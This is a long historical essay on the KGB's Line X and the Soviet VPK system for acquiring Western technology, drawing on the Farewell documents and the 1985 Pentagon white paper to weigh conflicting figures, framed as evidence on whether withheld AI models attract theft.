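# KGB Line X, Soviet collection of Western technology, and what it suggests for withheld AI models

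## The Soviet technology gap, Western export controls and the Farewell documents

Line X was the KGB's name for its officers abroad who collected Western science and technology. They answered to Directorate T, which the Soviet leadership set up in 1970 within the KGB's foreign intelligence arm. They mostly sought particular documents and machines that Soviet defence industries had requested. A government body, the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials), approved and paid for the requests, and the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU) and several civilian agencies tried to obtain the items. Western governments had little more than suspicions about this system until 1981, when Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer, began handing Directorate T's papers to French counter-intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell.

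Some developers now keep their most capable AI models from general release or offer them only to selected users, and one worry is that withholding a technology makes it a target. The Soviet programme is an unusually direct test of this worry, because some of its collection orders are now public, along with the collectors' own tallies of what they obtained. Using this evidence requires knowing what the Soviets lacked, what the West refused to sell them, and how far to trust papers that mostly remain secret.

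### Good at rockets, bad at factories

The standard description of the gap comes from Gus Weiss, an economist who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council. In *Duping the Soviets*, Weiss (1996) accepts the Soviet Union's reputation in pure science and its originality in rocket engineering, but describes managers who struggled to turn laboratory results into products, poor quality control, badly run factories, and hopeless cost accounting even in the defence sector. He puts the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at more than a decade. Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's former science adviser, later put it at 15 years, and thought the most striking sign of it was that the country had never built its own supercomputer.

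Pentagon analysts described much the same pattern in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985), the white paper that supplies most of the numbers on this subject. They rated Soviet materials, explosives and sensors for tanks, artillery and anti-aircraft missiles as roughly equal to Western ones or slightly better, and put the Soviets ahead in chemical warfare and parts of laser research. In their view, Soviet engineers were bad at designing, testing and integrating advanced devices and then making them in large numbers. The analysts blamed weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation from the West.

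The sources give different impressions of whether the gap was closing. The Pentagon wrote that the Soviets had narrowed the Western lead in nearly every key technology, especially microelectronics. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), a retrospective in the journal of an American association of former intelligence officers, reports that Vetrov's papers showed the Soviets were much further behind in computers than the CIA had believed. Both can be true, since the Soviets could have started further back than anyone thought and still made up ground by copying. But each side also had a reason for its emphasis. The Pentagon wanted tighter export controls, and a shrinking lead strengthened its case. Weiss belonged to a group in Ronald Reagan's White House who thought the Soviet economy was weak enough for outside pressure to matter.

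The Soviet Union had been collecting and copying Western technology for decades by 1970. Weiss lists industrial collection in Germany in the 1920s, the atomic bomb spies, the American B-29 bomber, and the Rolls-Royce Nene jet engine, whose Soviet copy powered the MiG-15 fighter. Oleson, following an unpublished study by the former FBI official David Major, traces Directorate T to a smaller KGB department from 1963. The 1970 decision therefore enlarged and reorganised an effort that already worked.

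### Détente and COCOM

Détente, the easing of relations that Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger pursued from the early 1970s, gave Soviet collectors far better access. Kissinger argued that trade and investment would draw the Soviet Union into the world economy, and that dependence on that economy would steady the political relationship. By Oleson's count, Moscow and Washington signed 29 treaties and agreements in 1972 and 1974, on trade, finance, the arts and arms control. In one, each side renounced "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage" over the other.

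Weiss thinks the Soviet leadership saw détente mainly as a way to get grain, credits and technology. He opens his article with a remark like this, which he says Leonid Brezhnev made to the Politburo in 1971, but he gives no source, so it shouldn't carry much weight. The Soviets' actions are better evidence. The two governments set up joint commissions on computers, nuclear energy, agriculture and the environment, and from 1972 the Soviet specialists attached to them, some of whom were Line X officers, toured American firms and laboratories. Weiss writes that in the same year the Soviets quietly bought a quarter of the American grain harvest while listening in on the grain dealers' telephone calls, and that this purchase was one of the things that made him and a few colleagues suspicious. Détente ended with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, after which Jimmy Carter cancelled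 several computer sales and stopped equipment bound for the Kama River truck plant.

Even at the height of détente, the West restricted what it sold to the Soviet Union. Since 1949, the United States and its allies had agreed on what not to sell to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM. Weiss calls it a NATO committee, which is not quite right, because its members came to include Japan and Australia, neither of which was in NATO. It had 17 members when it dissolved in March 1994.

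Members agreed on a list of products and technical data that were under embargo to the Soviet Union, the other Warsaw Pact states and China. An exporter who wanted to sell something beyond the permitted level needed a special exception, which any other member could veto. For many goods the list set a performance limit, so a modest computer could be exported but a powerful one could not. Governments moved these limits as technology and politics changed. In March 1974, for instance, Nixon allowed exports of somewhat more powerful computers while blocking the largest. "Withheld" in the Soviet case therefore usually meant the top end of a product range whose lower end was on sale. The most contested items were dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as the machines that make and test microchips.

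COCOM grew stricter after the Farewell case. At a 2012 colloquium in Paris, the law professor Bertrand Warusfel said that it became steadily harder for the Soviets to obtain Western technology legally after an agreement of 1984–85. *Quelles conséquences géopolitiques de l'affaire Farewell ?* (2021), from the French intelligence veterans' association AASSDN, reports his talk and adds that many of the regulations from those years were still in force.

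### Vladimir Vetrov

The fullest biography of Vetrov is *Farewell*, by the Russian journalist Sergei Kostin and Eric Raynaud, who examined records and interviewed his wife, his mistress and several intelligence officers. A review in the *Intel Officers Bookshelf* (2012), a section of the CIA's in-house journal, summarises their findings. Vetrov grew up in Moscow in a family with no KGB connections, became a mechanical engineer and took a job in a factory. The KGB recruited him in 1959, while it was expanding its foreign intelligence staff.

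In 1965 the KGB sent Vetrov to Paris to buy or steal technology useful to the Soviet military. He made friends with Jacques Prévost, a senior employee of the electronics firm Thomson-CSF who had ties to the DST, the French domestic counter-intelligence service. In 1970 Vetrov, drunk, drove his car into a light pole, and Prévost helped him hide the accident from his superiors. The French tried to recruit him at that stage but failed, according to the AASSDN's *L'affaire Farewell selon le Colonel Patrick Ferrand* (2021). A later posting to Canada ended early. Kostin and Raynaud believe that he accepted a recruitment offer there, but they could not discover whether anything came of it.

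Back in Moscow he worked in Directorate T, evaluating the material Line X sent home. According to the French veterans, he also prepared the files that the leadership had to approve before a collection operation could begin. The job was a position of trust, and it meant he would never go abroad again. He wrote a report proposing reforms, but his chiefs ignored it. He drank, and he began an affair with a colleague.

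Vetrov's motive for turning is unclear. Weiss calls it ideological. Oleson writes that Vetrov never asked for money or a new life in the West, and suspects he acted out of frustration with the system and a personal grudge. The CIA's reviewer, following Kostin and Raynaud, writes that he approached the French because he needed money. Kostin also reported that people who had known Vetrov laughed at the idea of him as a secret fighter against communism. The French veterans quote this remark to dispute it.

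Vetrov's choice of the DST was shrewd. Running agents in Moscow was the job of the French foreign service, the SDECE, but the KGB there watched SDECE officers and ignored the DST, and Vetrov believed that the SDECE had Soviet agents inside it. He made his offer in February 1981, by the reviewer's dating, and a French go-between collected the first papers in March, according to a notice for a later book by participants, the AASSDN's *Farewell* (2021). A French military attaché and his wife then took over, and Vetrov passed material by exchanging shopping baskets with the wife in a Moscow market. The CIA supplied a camera hidden in a pen. Oleson says it also helped the French watch for KGB surveillance, but the French veterans insist that the Americans had no part in the Moscow operation beyond supplying the camera and, early on, developing its film.

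François Mitterrand won the French presidency that May and inherited the operation. He had brought communist ministers into his government, which worried Washington, and in July he privately told Reagan about the source at the Ottawa economic summit. The French veterans think this did a lot to improve relations. The material went through Vice President George Bush to the CIA. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes it as "a large roomful of documents". The agency held it under the code name Kudo and guarded it closely because Vetrov was still supplying intelligence.

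In February 1982 Vetrov stopped turning up to meetings. He had killed a man and stabbed his mistress, who survived. Weiss says the dead man was a fellow KGB officer, killed in a Moscow park, while the French veterans say he was a policeman who came upon the scene. They give the official story as that the mistress had found stolen documents in Vetrov's jacket and was blackmailing him, but add that several other versions circulate and that nobody can verify any of them. A court sentenced him to 12 years, with no mention of espionage. He wrote from prison asking his wife to get help from his French friends, and the KGB intercepted the note. Its interrogators promised him a prison term if he confessed, but after he did, the authorities had him shot.

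Sources disagree about when Vetrov died. Weiss gives 1983, and Oleson, again following Major, gives January 1983. The CIA's reviewer gives 1985, and the usual date is 23 January 1985. The later date looks sounder because it agrees with the French veterans, who think the KGB uncovered the treason only after France had expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983. The one piece of evidence for the earlier date is Oleson's report that a Soviet minister told the French in January 1983 that Vetrov had been a CIA plant, which would mean that Moscow had already found him out. But Oleson takes this from a video documentary, and the passage mentions a French premier called Picard at a time when the premier was Pierre Mauroy. There is a smaller disagreement over Vetrov's rank. Weiss calls him a colonel, Oleson a lieutenant colonel, and the French veterans give him an engineer's grade equivalent to colonel.

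### What he handed over

Sources disagree about the size of the Farewell material, and none of those compared here cites an inventory. Weiss gives 4,000 documents, the French veterans nearly 4,000, and the report on the 2012 colloquium nearly 3,000. Oleson gives 4,000 pages, which would be much less material.

Accounts agree more closely about the contents. The papers included a list of the Soviet organisations that took part in scientific collection, and summary reports from Directorate T on its goals, achievements and failures. The failures were the most useful part to Western services because they showed what the Soviets would look for next. Vetrov also supplied the names of Line X officers. Weiss gives more than 200 officers in 10 KGB offices in the West, the French veterans exactly 222, and Oleson 250 in one place and more than 200 in another. Weiss also reports more than 100 leads on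 Western agents whom those officers had recruited. These were only leads because, by the French account, Vetrov did not know the agents' identities and could only help to describe them.

Some intelligence professionals doubted that one man in such a compartmentalised service could have seen so much. The French veterans reply that top-secret files on their way from the safes to the leadership sat in Vetrov's office for a few days, and that he photographed them there.

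### What a reader can check

Very few of the papers are public. The largest release came in the spring of 1985, when the newspaper *Le Monde* and the state television channel TF1 ran extracts. *Soviets Angry at French Leak* (Washington Post, 1985) describes the main one as a VPK report on what the aviation industry gained from espionage in 1979. The report listed 156 technical samples and 3,896 documents, which had saved the industry 48.6 million rubles. Engineers had adapted 87 of the samples and 346 of the documents, up from 64 and 316 the year before. Leonid Smirnov, the head of the VPK, signed another of the papers. *Soviets Spied on Embassy, French Say* (Dobbs, 1985) reports that he praised the special services and then complained about delays in analysing what they brought in. Since it includes this complaint, the paper was probably not written purely to impress superiors.

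The Soviet embassy in Paris called the papers fraudulent. Mitterrand came to suspect that the whole affair was an American manipulation, and in 1985 the head of the DST, Yves Bonnet, lost his post over it. But the leads were good. Oleson credits Vetrov's information with exposing Pierre Bourdiol, a French engineer; Manfred Rotsch, who headed the planning department of a West German aircraft company; and Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer. All three appear in the Pentagon's table of successful Soviet-bloc spies. As the French veterans point out, it is also hard to think of an objective that would have made it worthwhile for Moscow to plant the papers and lose so many of its own officers and agents.

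The papers are therefore fairly certain to be authentic. The figures drawn from them are less certain, and nearly all come from the 1985 white paper, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense issued that September as an update of a 1982 report to Congress. The white paper states only that the United States and its allies obtained the information directly, so the link to Vetrov is an inference. It is a strong one because the white paper describes an annual VPK report that gives the number of documents and samples obtained, the rubles saved and the requests satisfied, and *Le Monde* had printed the same kind of report five months earlier.

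The paper also argues a case. Its opening page accuses the West of "subsidizing the Soviet military buildup", and its stated purpose is to help protect Western technology. The underlying numbers are Soviet officials' assessments of their own programme. The paper concedes that Soviet managers tend to inflate savings to enhance their role, but in the same sentence it judges the VPK's estimates conservative, apparently because they leave out capital costs.

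The Pentagon reports that Soviet military researchers used about half of the hardware and about 20 percent of the documents they received. The figures in the 1979 aviation report work out to 56 percent of samples and 9 percent of documents. That report covers one industry in one year, but the hardware figures agree well. The gap in the document figures suggests either that the aviation industry was more selective or that the two reports defined "use" differently. The sources also roughly agree on the share of material that was American, which was 65 percent of stolen secrets in the French press papers and about 60 percent of the most significant acquisitions in the white paper.

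The white paper converts half a billion rubles of yearly purchasing funds into $1.4 billion, and almost half a billion rubles of research savings into $800 million. It uses one conversion rate for buying goods and another for paying researchers, so the ruble figures are safer to compare than the dollar figures.

The sources conflict most seriously on the success rate. Weiss writes that Line X fulfilled two-thirds to three-fourths of its collection requirements, while the white paper reports that the Soviets satisfied about one-third of all requirements in a given year, with the rest still open. Weiss may have meant a cumulative figure. He may also have misremembered the white paper's statement that the intelligence services, rather than the civilian agencies, had filled 60 to 70 percent of the *fulfilled* requirements. Either way, the one-third figure is better supported because it fits the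 white paper's other totals. A third of some 3,500 requirements a year makes nearly 6,000 over five years, and the Pentagon expected the 1981–85 plan to end with more than 5,000 fulfilled.

The same caution applies to Weiss's article as a whole. He was present for much of what he describes, and he reports the success of an operation he had proposed himself, which slipped doctored goods to Line X. His seven notes cite memoirs, histories and a conversation with a NASA administrator, but no Farewell document.

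The early press accounts of Farewell contradict each other. In January 1986 the French journalist Thierry Wolton published a book on the KGB in France, written with help from French intelligence officials, and two wire stories about it appeared within a week of each other. The Washington Times' *KGB mole aided Paris, book says* (1986) describes Farewell as an agent stationed in Paris who left in November 1982. NZPA's *Farewell's tips unmasked Soviet agent* describes him as working in Moscow and vanishing in 1983. The second story also reports Wolton's claim that Farewell's handler used the documents to write an article on Soviet technological espionage, which appeared in a French defence journal in December 1983. If so, that article was the first public use of the documents, more than a year before *Le Monde* used them.

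Russian testimony might settle some of this, but the organisers of the 2012 colloquium in Paris could find no historian or witness from Russia who was able and willing to speak about the effects of the affair.

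## How Soviet industry decided what to collect

According to the 1985 white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Soviet officials compared every major project, civilian or military, with the best Western technology before approving it for development, and Soviet standards required designers to repeat the comparison at several later stages. A design bureau whose radar compared badly with an American one therefore had good reason to want the American documentation.

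The research institutes and design bureaus of the defence industries did much of this comparing by reading Western scientific and industrial literature, which Soviet agencies collected on a huge scale. Staff at the institutes and bureaus also used some secret material, such as intercepted communications. When they found a Western advance relevant to their work, they drafted a request for it. Most requests must therefore have concerned things the requesters already knew existed, often because someone in the West had published something about them.

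Soviet industry sometimes requested Western technology for work its own engineers could have done. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs*, the Soviet navy sometimes lacked a technology its programmes needed, while in other cases Soviet industry could have made the equipment but preferred to spend its resources on something more urgent. The navy's acquisitions included two very large floating dry docks, which the Soviets bought legally from Japan and Sweden. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow’s Technology Parasites* (1984), American intelligence experts thought that no Soviet shipyard could have built them without major alterations and interruptions to weapons programmes. The tank industry also asked for Western technology, although the Pentagon rated the Soviets as equal to or better than the West in that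 field.

### The VPK and its ministries

Twelve industrial ministries sent requests to the VPK, and nine of their ministers were full members of the commission. Some of these nine ministries had names that did not reveal what they made. Machine Building made projectiles and explosives, General Machine Building made strategic missiles and spacecraft, and Medium Machine Building made nuclear weapons and high-energy lasers. The Ministry of the Defence Industry handled armour and electro-optics, and the Radio Ministry handled radar and large computers. The other four ministers headed Aviation, Communications Equipment, Shipbuilding and Electronics. The chemical, electrical equipment and petroleum ministries could also make requests, but their ministers are not on the white paper's list of full members.

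Besides collecting Western technology, the VPK coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons, acting as the link between the Ministry of Defence, which ordered them, and the ministries that designed and built them. It enforced schedules and had enough power to get around the usual delays of the Soviet economy. Grier (1985), in *Pentagon sheds light on how West's technology ends up in Soviet weapons*, called it "a Sears catalog store for the Soviet high command", after the American mail-order company. The commission decided which requests to fund, but it consisted largely of the ministers whose staff had written them, and the same ministries later judged how useful the results had been.

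The Technical Centre, part of the State Committee for Science and Technology, stood between the ministries and the VPK. Air & Space Forces Magazine, drawing on CIA testimony to Congress, describes it as a clearing house for the whole system. Its staff compiled, reviewed and prioritized the ministries' requests. The VPK then made the final decision on each request, set a spending limit and assigned the order to one or more collectors. American analysts call an approved request a "requirement".

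The collectors were the KGB, the GRU, the Ministry of Foreign Trade, the Academy of Sciences, the State Committee for Science and Technology, and a state committee for foreign economic relations. Soviet officials regarded all six as intelligence collectors when they worked on VPK requirements, even if they only did open work such as attending a conference.

It is less clear how Soviet officials chose between buying and stealing technology. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the State Committee for Science and Technology controlled the scarce foreign currency for legal purchases of uncontrolled goods, and called in the intelligence services when open and legal means failed. The committee also had to approve requests from ministries outside the defence sector, which may be why Weiss names it alongside the VPK as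 a source of Line X's orders. But the few defence requirements that are public do not show officials trying open and legal means first. The VPK gave one to the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the KGB together, and another, for technical documentation, to the KGB alone.

Collectors delivered what they obtained to the Technical Centre. Its staff recorded and evaluated each item, passed it to the ministries that could use it, and checked that institutes, design bureaus and factories were taking account of it in their studies. Every institute and design bureau had to send the centre a monthly report on what it had gained from foreign technology. In one of the papers that reached the French press, Smirnov complained about slow analysis, probably referring to this stage.

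The VPK compiled the ministries' evaluations in its annual report, the kind of document *Le Monde* excerpted in 1985. It sent the report to the head of the Soviet government and to the Central Committee of the Communist Party, with copies to the collectors' headquarters, so the KGB could see how the ministries rated it.

Most of the figures in the rest of this section come from these reports. A panel that reviewed US intelligence for the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* traced the totals for 1976–80 to one of them. The panel also confirmed that the white paper documents information from the Farewell papers, which the Pentagon had not stated.

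The panel also mentions that a senior French counter-intelligence official published an outline of the Soviet system in 1983 under the pseudonym Henri Regnard. This fits Wolton's account that Farewell's handler wrote an article that year, although the panel does not say that Regnard was the handler.

The system survived its exposure. A later National Academies panel reported in *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology* that the VPK was still directing the choice of requirements after 1990.

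### What a requirement contained

For broad subjects, such as the American Space Shuttle or the guidance system of the TOW anti-tank missile, the VPK first gave collectors general guidance, then issued requirements for specific items. Each requirement identified the item, the ministry that wanted it, its priority, the budget, the collectors responsible, the most likely source and how long the requirement would stay valid. The VPK probably revised the list every year. By the mid-1980s it was issuing 3,000 to 5,000 requirements a year, counting new, amended and reapproved ones.

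The white paper reproduces parts of three requirements.

| | IBM computer documentation | Cruise missile memory | Memory tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Mid-1970s | Late 1970s | Early 1980s |
| Ministry asking | Radio | Aviation, Communications Equipment and Electronics, jointly | Electronics |
| Item | Technical documentation on IBM 370 models 145, 158 and 168; operating system data from 1974 or later; information about new IBM projects | Electronic components and programming devices for the memory of a cruise missile's digital computer; samples and documents | Xincom equipment for testing semiconductor memory; sample and documents |
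| Priority | Not given | A-I, "most critical" | B-I |
| Spending limit | Not given | 170,000 rubles | 4,500,000 rubles |
| Collector | KGB | KGB | Ministry of Foreign Trade and KGB |

The IBM requirement came from the ministry that built Soviet mainframe computers. Its engineers were modeling their own Ryad series on the IBM 370, which explains the exact model numbers in the order. They also insisted on recent operating system data, so they were trying to keep up with IBM's software changes. The last part of the order, for information about new IBM projects, is unusually open-ended because the ministry could not yet name the machines it was asking about.

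The cruise missile requirement was narrower and more urgent. The Soviets were developing long-range cruise missiles that needed large onboard digital memories for navigation, and they had a history of reliability problems with onboard computers. The requirement's A-I code meant that the item might solve a problem in producing a future weapon. The white paper attributes the high priority to this code, the "most critical" label and the benefit to three ministries at once. The requesters wanted help with one component of a missile that Soviet engineers were building themselves, rather than an entire American missile to copy.

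The tester, made by Xincom, a part of the American firm Fairchild, checked memory chips. The code B-I meant that it would greatly reduce the time and cost of producing new weapons. The Electronics Ministry wanted one machine and its documentation to copy, and wanted to buy more in quantity for its production lines. This would explain the large budget and the involvement of the Ministry of Foreign Trade. The collectors got a tester, and according to the white paper, copying its design concepts saved Soviet engineers several hundred man-years of development. The original could also help them copy Western chips.

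Both sums are slightly uncertain because the machine-read text of the white paper contains errors. The sums in the table come from the more legible copy, which Gates (1985) enclosed with *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*. The Defense Department's copy is garbled at both points, but its legible digits, "170" and a leading "4", match those sums.

Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, posted the white paper to several sympathetic people in Washington and elsewhere on the day the Pentagon published it. He told them that it did not identify the organisation that had prepared it, but that they "may find the graphics and style familiar". This is close to an admission that the CIA wrote it.

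According to the white paper, the VPK also approved more than 50,000 rubles each for documents on the Space Shuttle's control system and for work on high-energy lasers, and more than 200,000 for selected research documents on American missile defence. It approved more than 1,250,000 rubles for an American MK 46 torpedo and more than 50,000 for a radio from the U-2 spy plane. So documents could receive as much money as hardware, and a machine for testing memory chips had a much larger budget than a torpedo. As far as the analysts could tell, though, most of the VPK's requirements for "technology" were for hardware only.

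Requirements often named the firm that had the item, and sometimes a person. The white paper ranks the Pentagon's 100 largest contractors of 1983 by how often Soviet requirements named them as sources during selected periods in the late 1970s and early 1980s. General Electric came first, followed by Boeing and Lockheed. General Dynamics, the largest contractor by value, came eighth. Nine of the ten most frequently named firms were in aerospace, and the tenth was the chemical company Du Pont, 80th by value. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 71st by value, came 13th. Some orders directed collectors to universities or specific scientific conferences, and requirements from the late 1970s named at least 35 conferences.

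### How much money, how many orders, how many filled

The VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year for 3,500 requirements, an average of roughly 140,000 rubles each. The cruise missile memory was allotted about the average, and the tester about 30 times as much. The average is only a guide to spending because the individual sums were ceilings. Most requirements stayed open from one year to the next, so the VPK may have left much of the fund unspent.

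A congressional source warned Grier that the real dollar value of the fund might be much lower than the white paper's $1.4 billion. The half-billion rubles was what the Soviets budgeted to acquire Western technology, but Grier's article in the *Christian Science Monitor* presents it as what they saved each year by acquiring it. The mistake is easy to make because the white paper also reports that two ministries saved almost half a billion rubles over five years.

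The number 3,500 is also easy to misread because the white paper uses it for two different things. The VPK issued more than 3,500 requirements each year in the early 1980s, while collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 over the whole 1976–80 five-year plan.

A rough calculation shows that these figures are consistent. According to the white paper, the number of requirements grew about 15 percent a year. If the list grew at that rate to reach 3,500 in 1981, the five annual lists from 1976 to 1980 held about 11,700 entries, a third of which is 3,900. The third reported in the white paper includes partly filled requirements, so somewhat over 3,500 fully satisfied ones is about what one would expect.

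The National Academies panel, however, writes that the same 3,500 made up 50 percent of the total, which implies only about 7,000 requirements over the five years. Unfilled requirements probably went back on the next year's list, so they would appear several times across the annual lists but only once in the panel's total. If so, the collectors met about a third of the list in any one year and about half of all the requirements over the five years.

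The 15 percent annual growth figure fits the 1981–85 plan less well. The Pentagon expected the Soviets to fulfill 5,000 or more requirements in that period, a little over 1,000 a year, or about 30 percent of a list of 3,500. But if the list had kept growing by 15 percent a year, it would have passed 6,000 by 1985, and collectors working at the same pace would have filled only about a sixth of it that year. Either the list's growth slowed, as the range of 3,000 to 5,000 suggests, or the forecast was too low.

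Weiss's estimate that Line X met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements is less surprising when compared with the five-year figure. The panel's 50 percent counts only fully satisfied requirements, and adding the partly satisfied ones would bring it closer to his range. He was also describing one collector, while the other figures cover all of them, and Line X may have been given requirements that suited it better. There is little evidence for this. The white paper estimates that the GRU probably met ten times as many requirements as the KGB for the communications ministry, and two to five times as many for four other ministries. These are counts, not success rates, so they do not refute Weiss's estimate, but they give no sign that Line X was unusually effective.

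American analysts thought the low annual rate of one-third strongly suggested that Western security and export controls were having an effect. The controls may have had an effect, but the published figures do not give reasons for the failures. A requirement could also go unfilled because its budget was too small, its wording was vague, or collectors spent their time on higher-priority orders.

The analysts thought the 15 percent growth showed that Soviet industry still depended on the West and that earlier successes had raised expectations. This is plausible, but the system also encouraged requests. The money came from a national fund, and every major project had to be compared with the West, so a design bureau probably had little to lose by asking.

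Soviet evaluators placed only 5 to 10 percent of the 3,500 requirements that the collectors met, or 175 to 350 in five years, among the most significant for military research. During the plan, the collectors obtained more than 30,000 pieces of hardware and over 400,000 documents in response to VPK requirements, or about nine pieces and more than 100 documents for each requirement they met.

About half of the satisfied requirements served two industries, electronics and communications equipment. Aviation came next, followed by radar and computers. The missile and space industry was near the bottom of the twelve, which fits the Soviet reputation in rocketry. The ranking counts only the requests that collectors filled, so it also reflects how easy the items were to get. The ranking by hardware received was different. The petroleum industry was last in requirements met but third in hardware,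 with over 1,500 pieces, and the chemical industry was fifth in requirements met but second to electronics in hardware, with almost 4,000 pieces.

All these totals exclude a second programme, which the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran separately from the VPK's. The VPK mostly wanted single examples to study and copy, while the second programme used trade diversion to obtain manufacturing and test equipment in larger numbers for direct use on Soviet production lines. The same industrial ministries sent requests to both programmes, sometimes for the same products, and sometimes the same Soviet officers worked on both. The Xincom tester would have suited either programme, because the Electronics Ministry wanted both to copy it and to buy it in volume.

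## How Line X and the other collectors obtained Western technology

Line X was a small part of the Soviet collection effort. According to the 1985 white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Directorate T had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. The GRU had about 1,500 officers abroad, and collecting scientific material was part of the job for all of them. Both services passed orders on to their East European counterparts. The Ministry of Foreign Trade, the Academy of Sciences and two state committees also collected for the VPK, mostly in the open.

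### The intelligence services

Most Line X officers had trained and worked as scientists or engineers. The KGB placed them in embassies as science attachés or commercial staff, in trade missions and international organisations, and on academic exchanges. These jobs gave them an ordinary reason to visit laboratories and ask technical questions. American analysts thought the largest groups worked in Bonn, Cologne, London, New York, Tokyo and Vienna, and in Paris until the French expulsions of 1983. If their figure of 300 officers is right, and all the officers Vetrov named were still in their posts, his 200 to 250 names covered at least two-thirds of Line X.

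Line X also liked to use "acceptance engineers". A Soviet customer that ordered machinery from a Western manufacturer could send an inspector to the factory to check quality, usually for a year or longer. Some were intelligence officers, and others were engineers whom the services had pressed into helping. They stole production data and looked for employees worth recruiting, mostly at companies in Western Europe and Japan.

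The GRU had no equivalent of Directorate T. Its four geographic directorates ran technology collection along with their other work, supported by an analytical directorate in Moscow. Most GRU officers had a technical education and years in a military specialism. Every Soviet military attaché belonged to the GRU. Other officers worked for Aeroflot, the state airline, or Morflot, the merchant marine, and these jobs made it easier to ship hardware home. The GRU used academic exchanges less than the KGB did.

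The GRU met an estimated ten times as many requirements as the KGB for the communications ministry, five times as many for the ministries that made munitions and missiles, and twice as many for those that made nuclear weapons and radars. American analysts attributed this lead to the GRU's scientific orientation, bolder style, wider choice of cover jobs and better grasp of what its customers wanted. The GRU also had five times as many officers abroad as Line X, which may explain much of the difference, since only its lead in communications exceeded that ratio. But GRU officers also had to collect ordinary military intelligence, so they may still have been more productive in the time they spent on technology.

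The two services look more evenly matched in the white paper's list of 33 selected acquisitions. The GRU obtained 11 alone, the KGB nine alone, and the two share credit for seven. The GRU dominated naval technology, including documents on the American MK 48 torpedo and the steam catapults of aircraft carriers. The KGB obtained the documents on the Space Shuttle and the Phoenix air-to-air missile. American analysts chose these examples, so the count is only a rough guide.

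### East European help

The KGB relied on allied services more than the GRU did. In 1980, just over half of what Directorate T received came from partner services, above all those of East Germany and Czechoslovakia. East Germany's foreign intelligence service had its own science and technology sector from 1971, and about a third of its staff worked permanently on military technology. The Soviets coordinated this work through liaison offices at KGB and GRU headquarters and through advisers in the allied capitals. They often paid the allied countries with economic concessions, and the CIA's 1982 paper described the East European services as "liberally paid".

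The allied services may have been more successful than the Soviets at collecting the most important defence technologies in the United States. Their officers faced lighter travel restrictions in some countries, including the United States. Western contacts tended to see a Pole or a Hungarian as less of a threat than a Russian, and may not have realised that the material would go to Moscow. In Western Europe, Czechoslovak and East German officers probably found it easier to fit in than Soviet officers did.

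The Pentagon's table of successful spies supports this view, although it has only five entries. Two of them, William Bell and James Harper, were American engineers, both run by Poland's intelligence service. Harper passed on documents about missile defence and the basing of long-range missiles, which he got through a woman who worked for a Californian contractor and later became his wife. According to the FBI, a team of 20 KGB analysts was involved when he delivered some of the documents in Warsaw in June 1980.

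### Which collectors supplied the best material

The intelligence services, including those of Eastern Europe, met 60 to 70 percent of the VPK requirements that collectors fully satisfied in the late 1970s and early 1980s. They met about 90 percent of the small group that Soviet evaluators judged most significant for military research. The Academy of Sciences and the state committees for science and for foreign economic relations met about 20 percent of the total but only about 5 percent of the most significant group. A requirement met by the intelligence services was therefore five or six times as likely to be judged most significant as one met by those three bodies.

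If these shares held for the whole of the 1976–80 plan, the scientific bodies met about 700 requirements, of which between 9 and 18 were top-rated, and the intelligence services met between about 160 and 315 top-rated requirements.

The Ministry of Foreign Trade helped meet about 15 percent of the total, and tried to fill most of its orders openly. It specialised in hardware, especially chip-making machines and communications equipment. It met about 9 percent of the satisfied requirements marked "most critical". That label probably refers to the priority the VPK gave an order in advance, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the evaluators' ratings.

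The 90 percent figure overstates what the intelligence services did alone, because it includes every top-rated acquisition in which one of them took part, even if a civilian agency helped. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 1984 that the KGB and GRU accounted for about 70 percent of the most significant military-related items. The East European contribution could explain the gap, or analysts may have revised their estimate during the following year.

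The comparison also depends on which orders each collector received. American analysts believed that Soviet officials considered defence contractors difficult targets and assigned them mainly to the intelligence services. A service that received most of the orders for secret weapon designs would supply most of the highly rated material, even if the Academy's scientists were equally good at their own kind of collecting. So the figures don't show that a KGB officer would have done better than a physicist with the same order.

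A panel of the National Academies warned that Soviet officials may have exaggerated successes in the Farewell papers to please their superiors. Exaggeration would raise the totals, but it is less obvious why it would favour one collector over another, since the industrial ministries rated the material. Perhaps some officials thought it prudent to rate the KGB's material generously.

The same panel judged espionage the most significant way the West lost technology. It used "espionage" to mean covert activity to obtain classified information. That is one method, whereas the earlier 90 percent figure describes a group of collectors who used many methods. Intelligence officers also gathered many unclassified documents, which made up about 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents the Soviets acquired each year. The panel complained that American intelligence agencies did not separate espionage,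 diversion and open acquisition carefully enough in their reporting.

### Delegations and exchanges

Weiss describes how the leading scientists and managers of the Soviet computer and electronics industry got into American chip companies during détente. They applied for visas to visit one firm, the Uranus Liquid Crystal Watch Company of Mineola, Long Island. Three days before they were due to arrive, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor company to the itinerary, which left the Defense Department too little time to object. This was legal, and Weiss took it as a sign that Line X had studied the American regulations. He doesn't record what the visitors learned.

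Weiss also writes that about a third of the members of a 100-strong agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers, and that a Soviet guest at Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples from the factory floor. In 1973 the Soviets offered to buy 50 transport aircraft from Lockheed, which was in financial trouble, if the company would build and equip an aircraft-manufacturing complex in the Soviet Union. They made Boeing a similar offer, hoping to extract technical data from both companies as they competed. Weiss gives no source for these stories.

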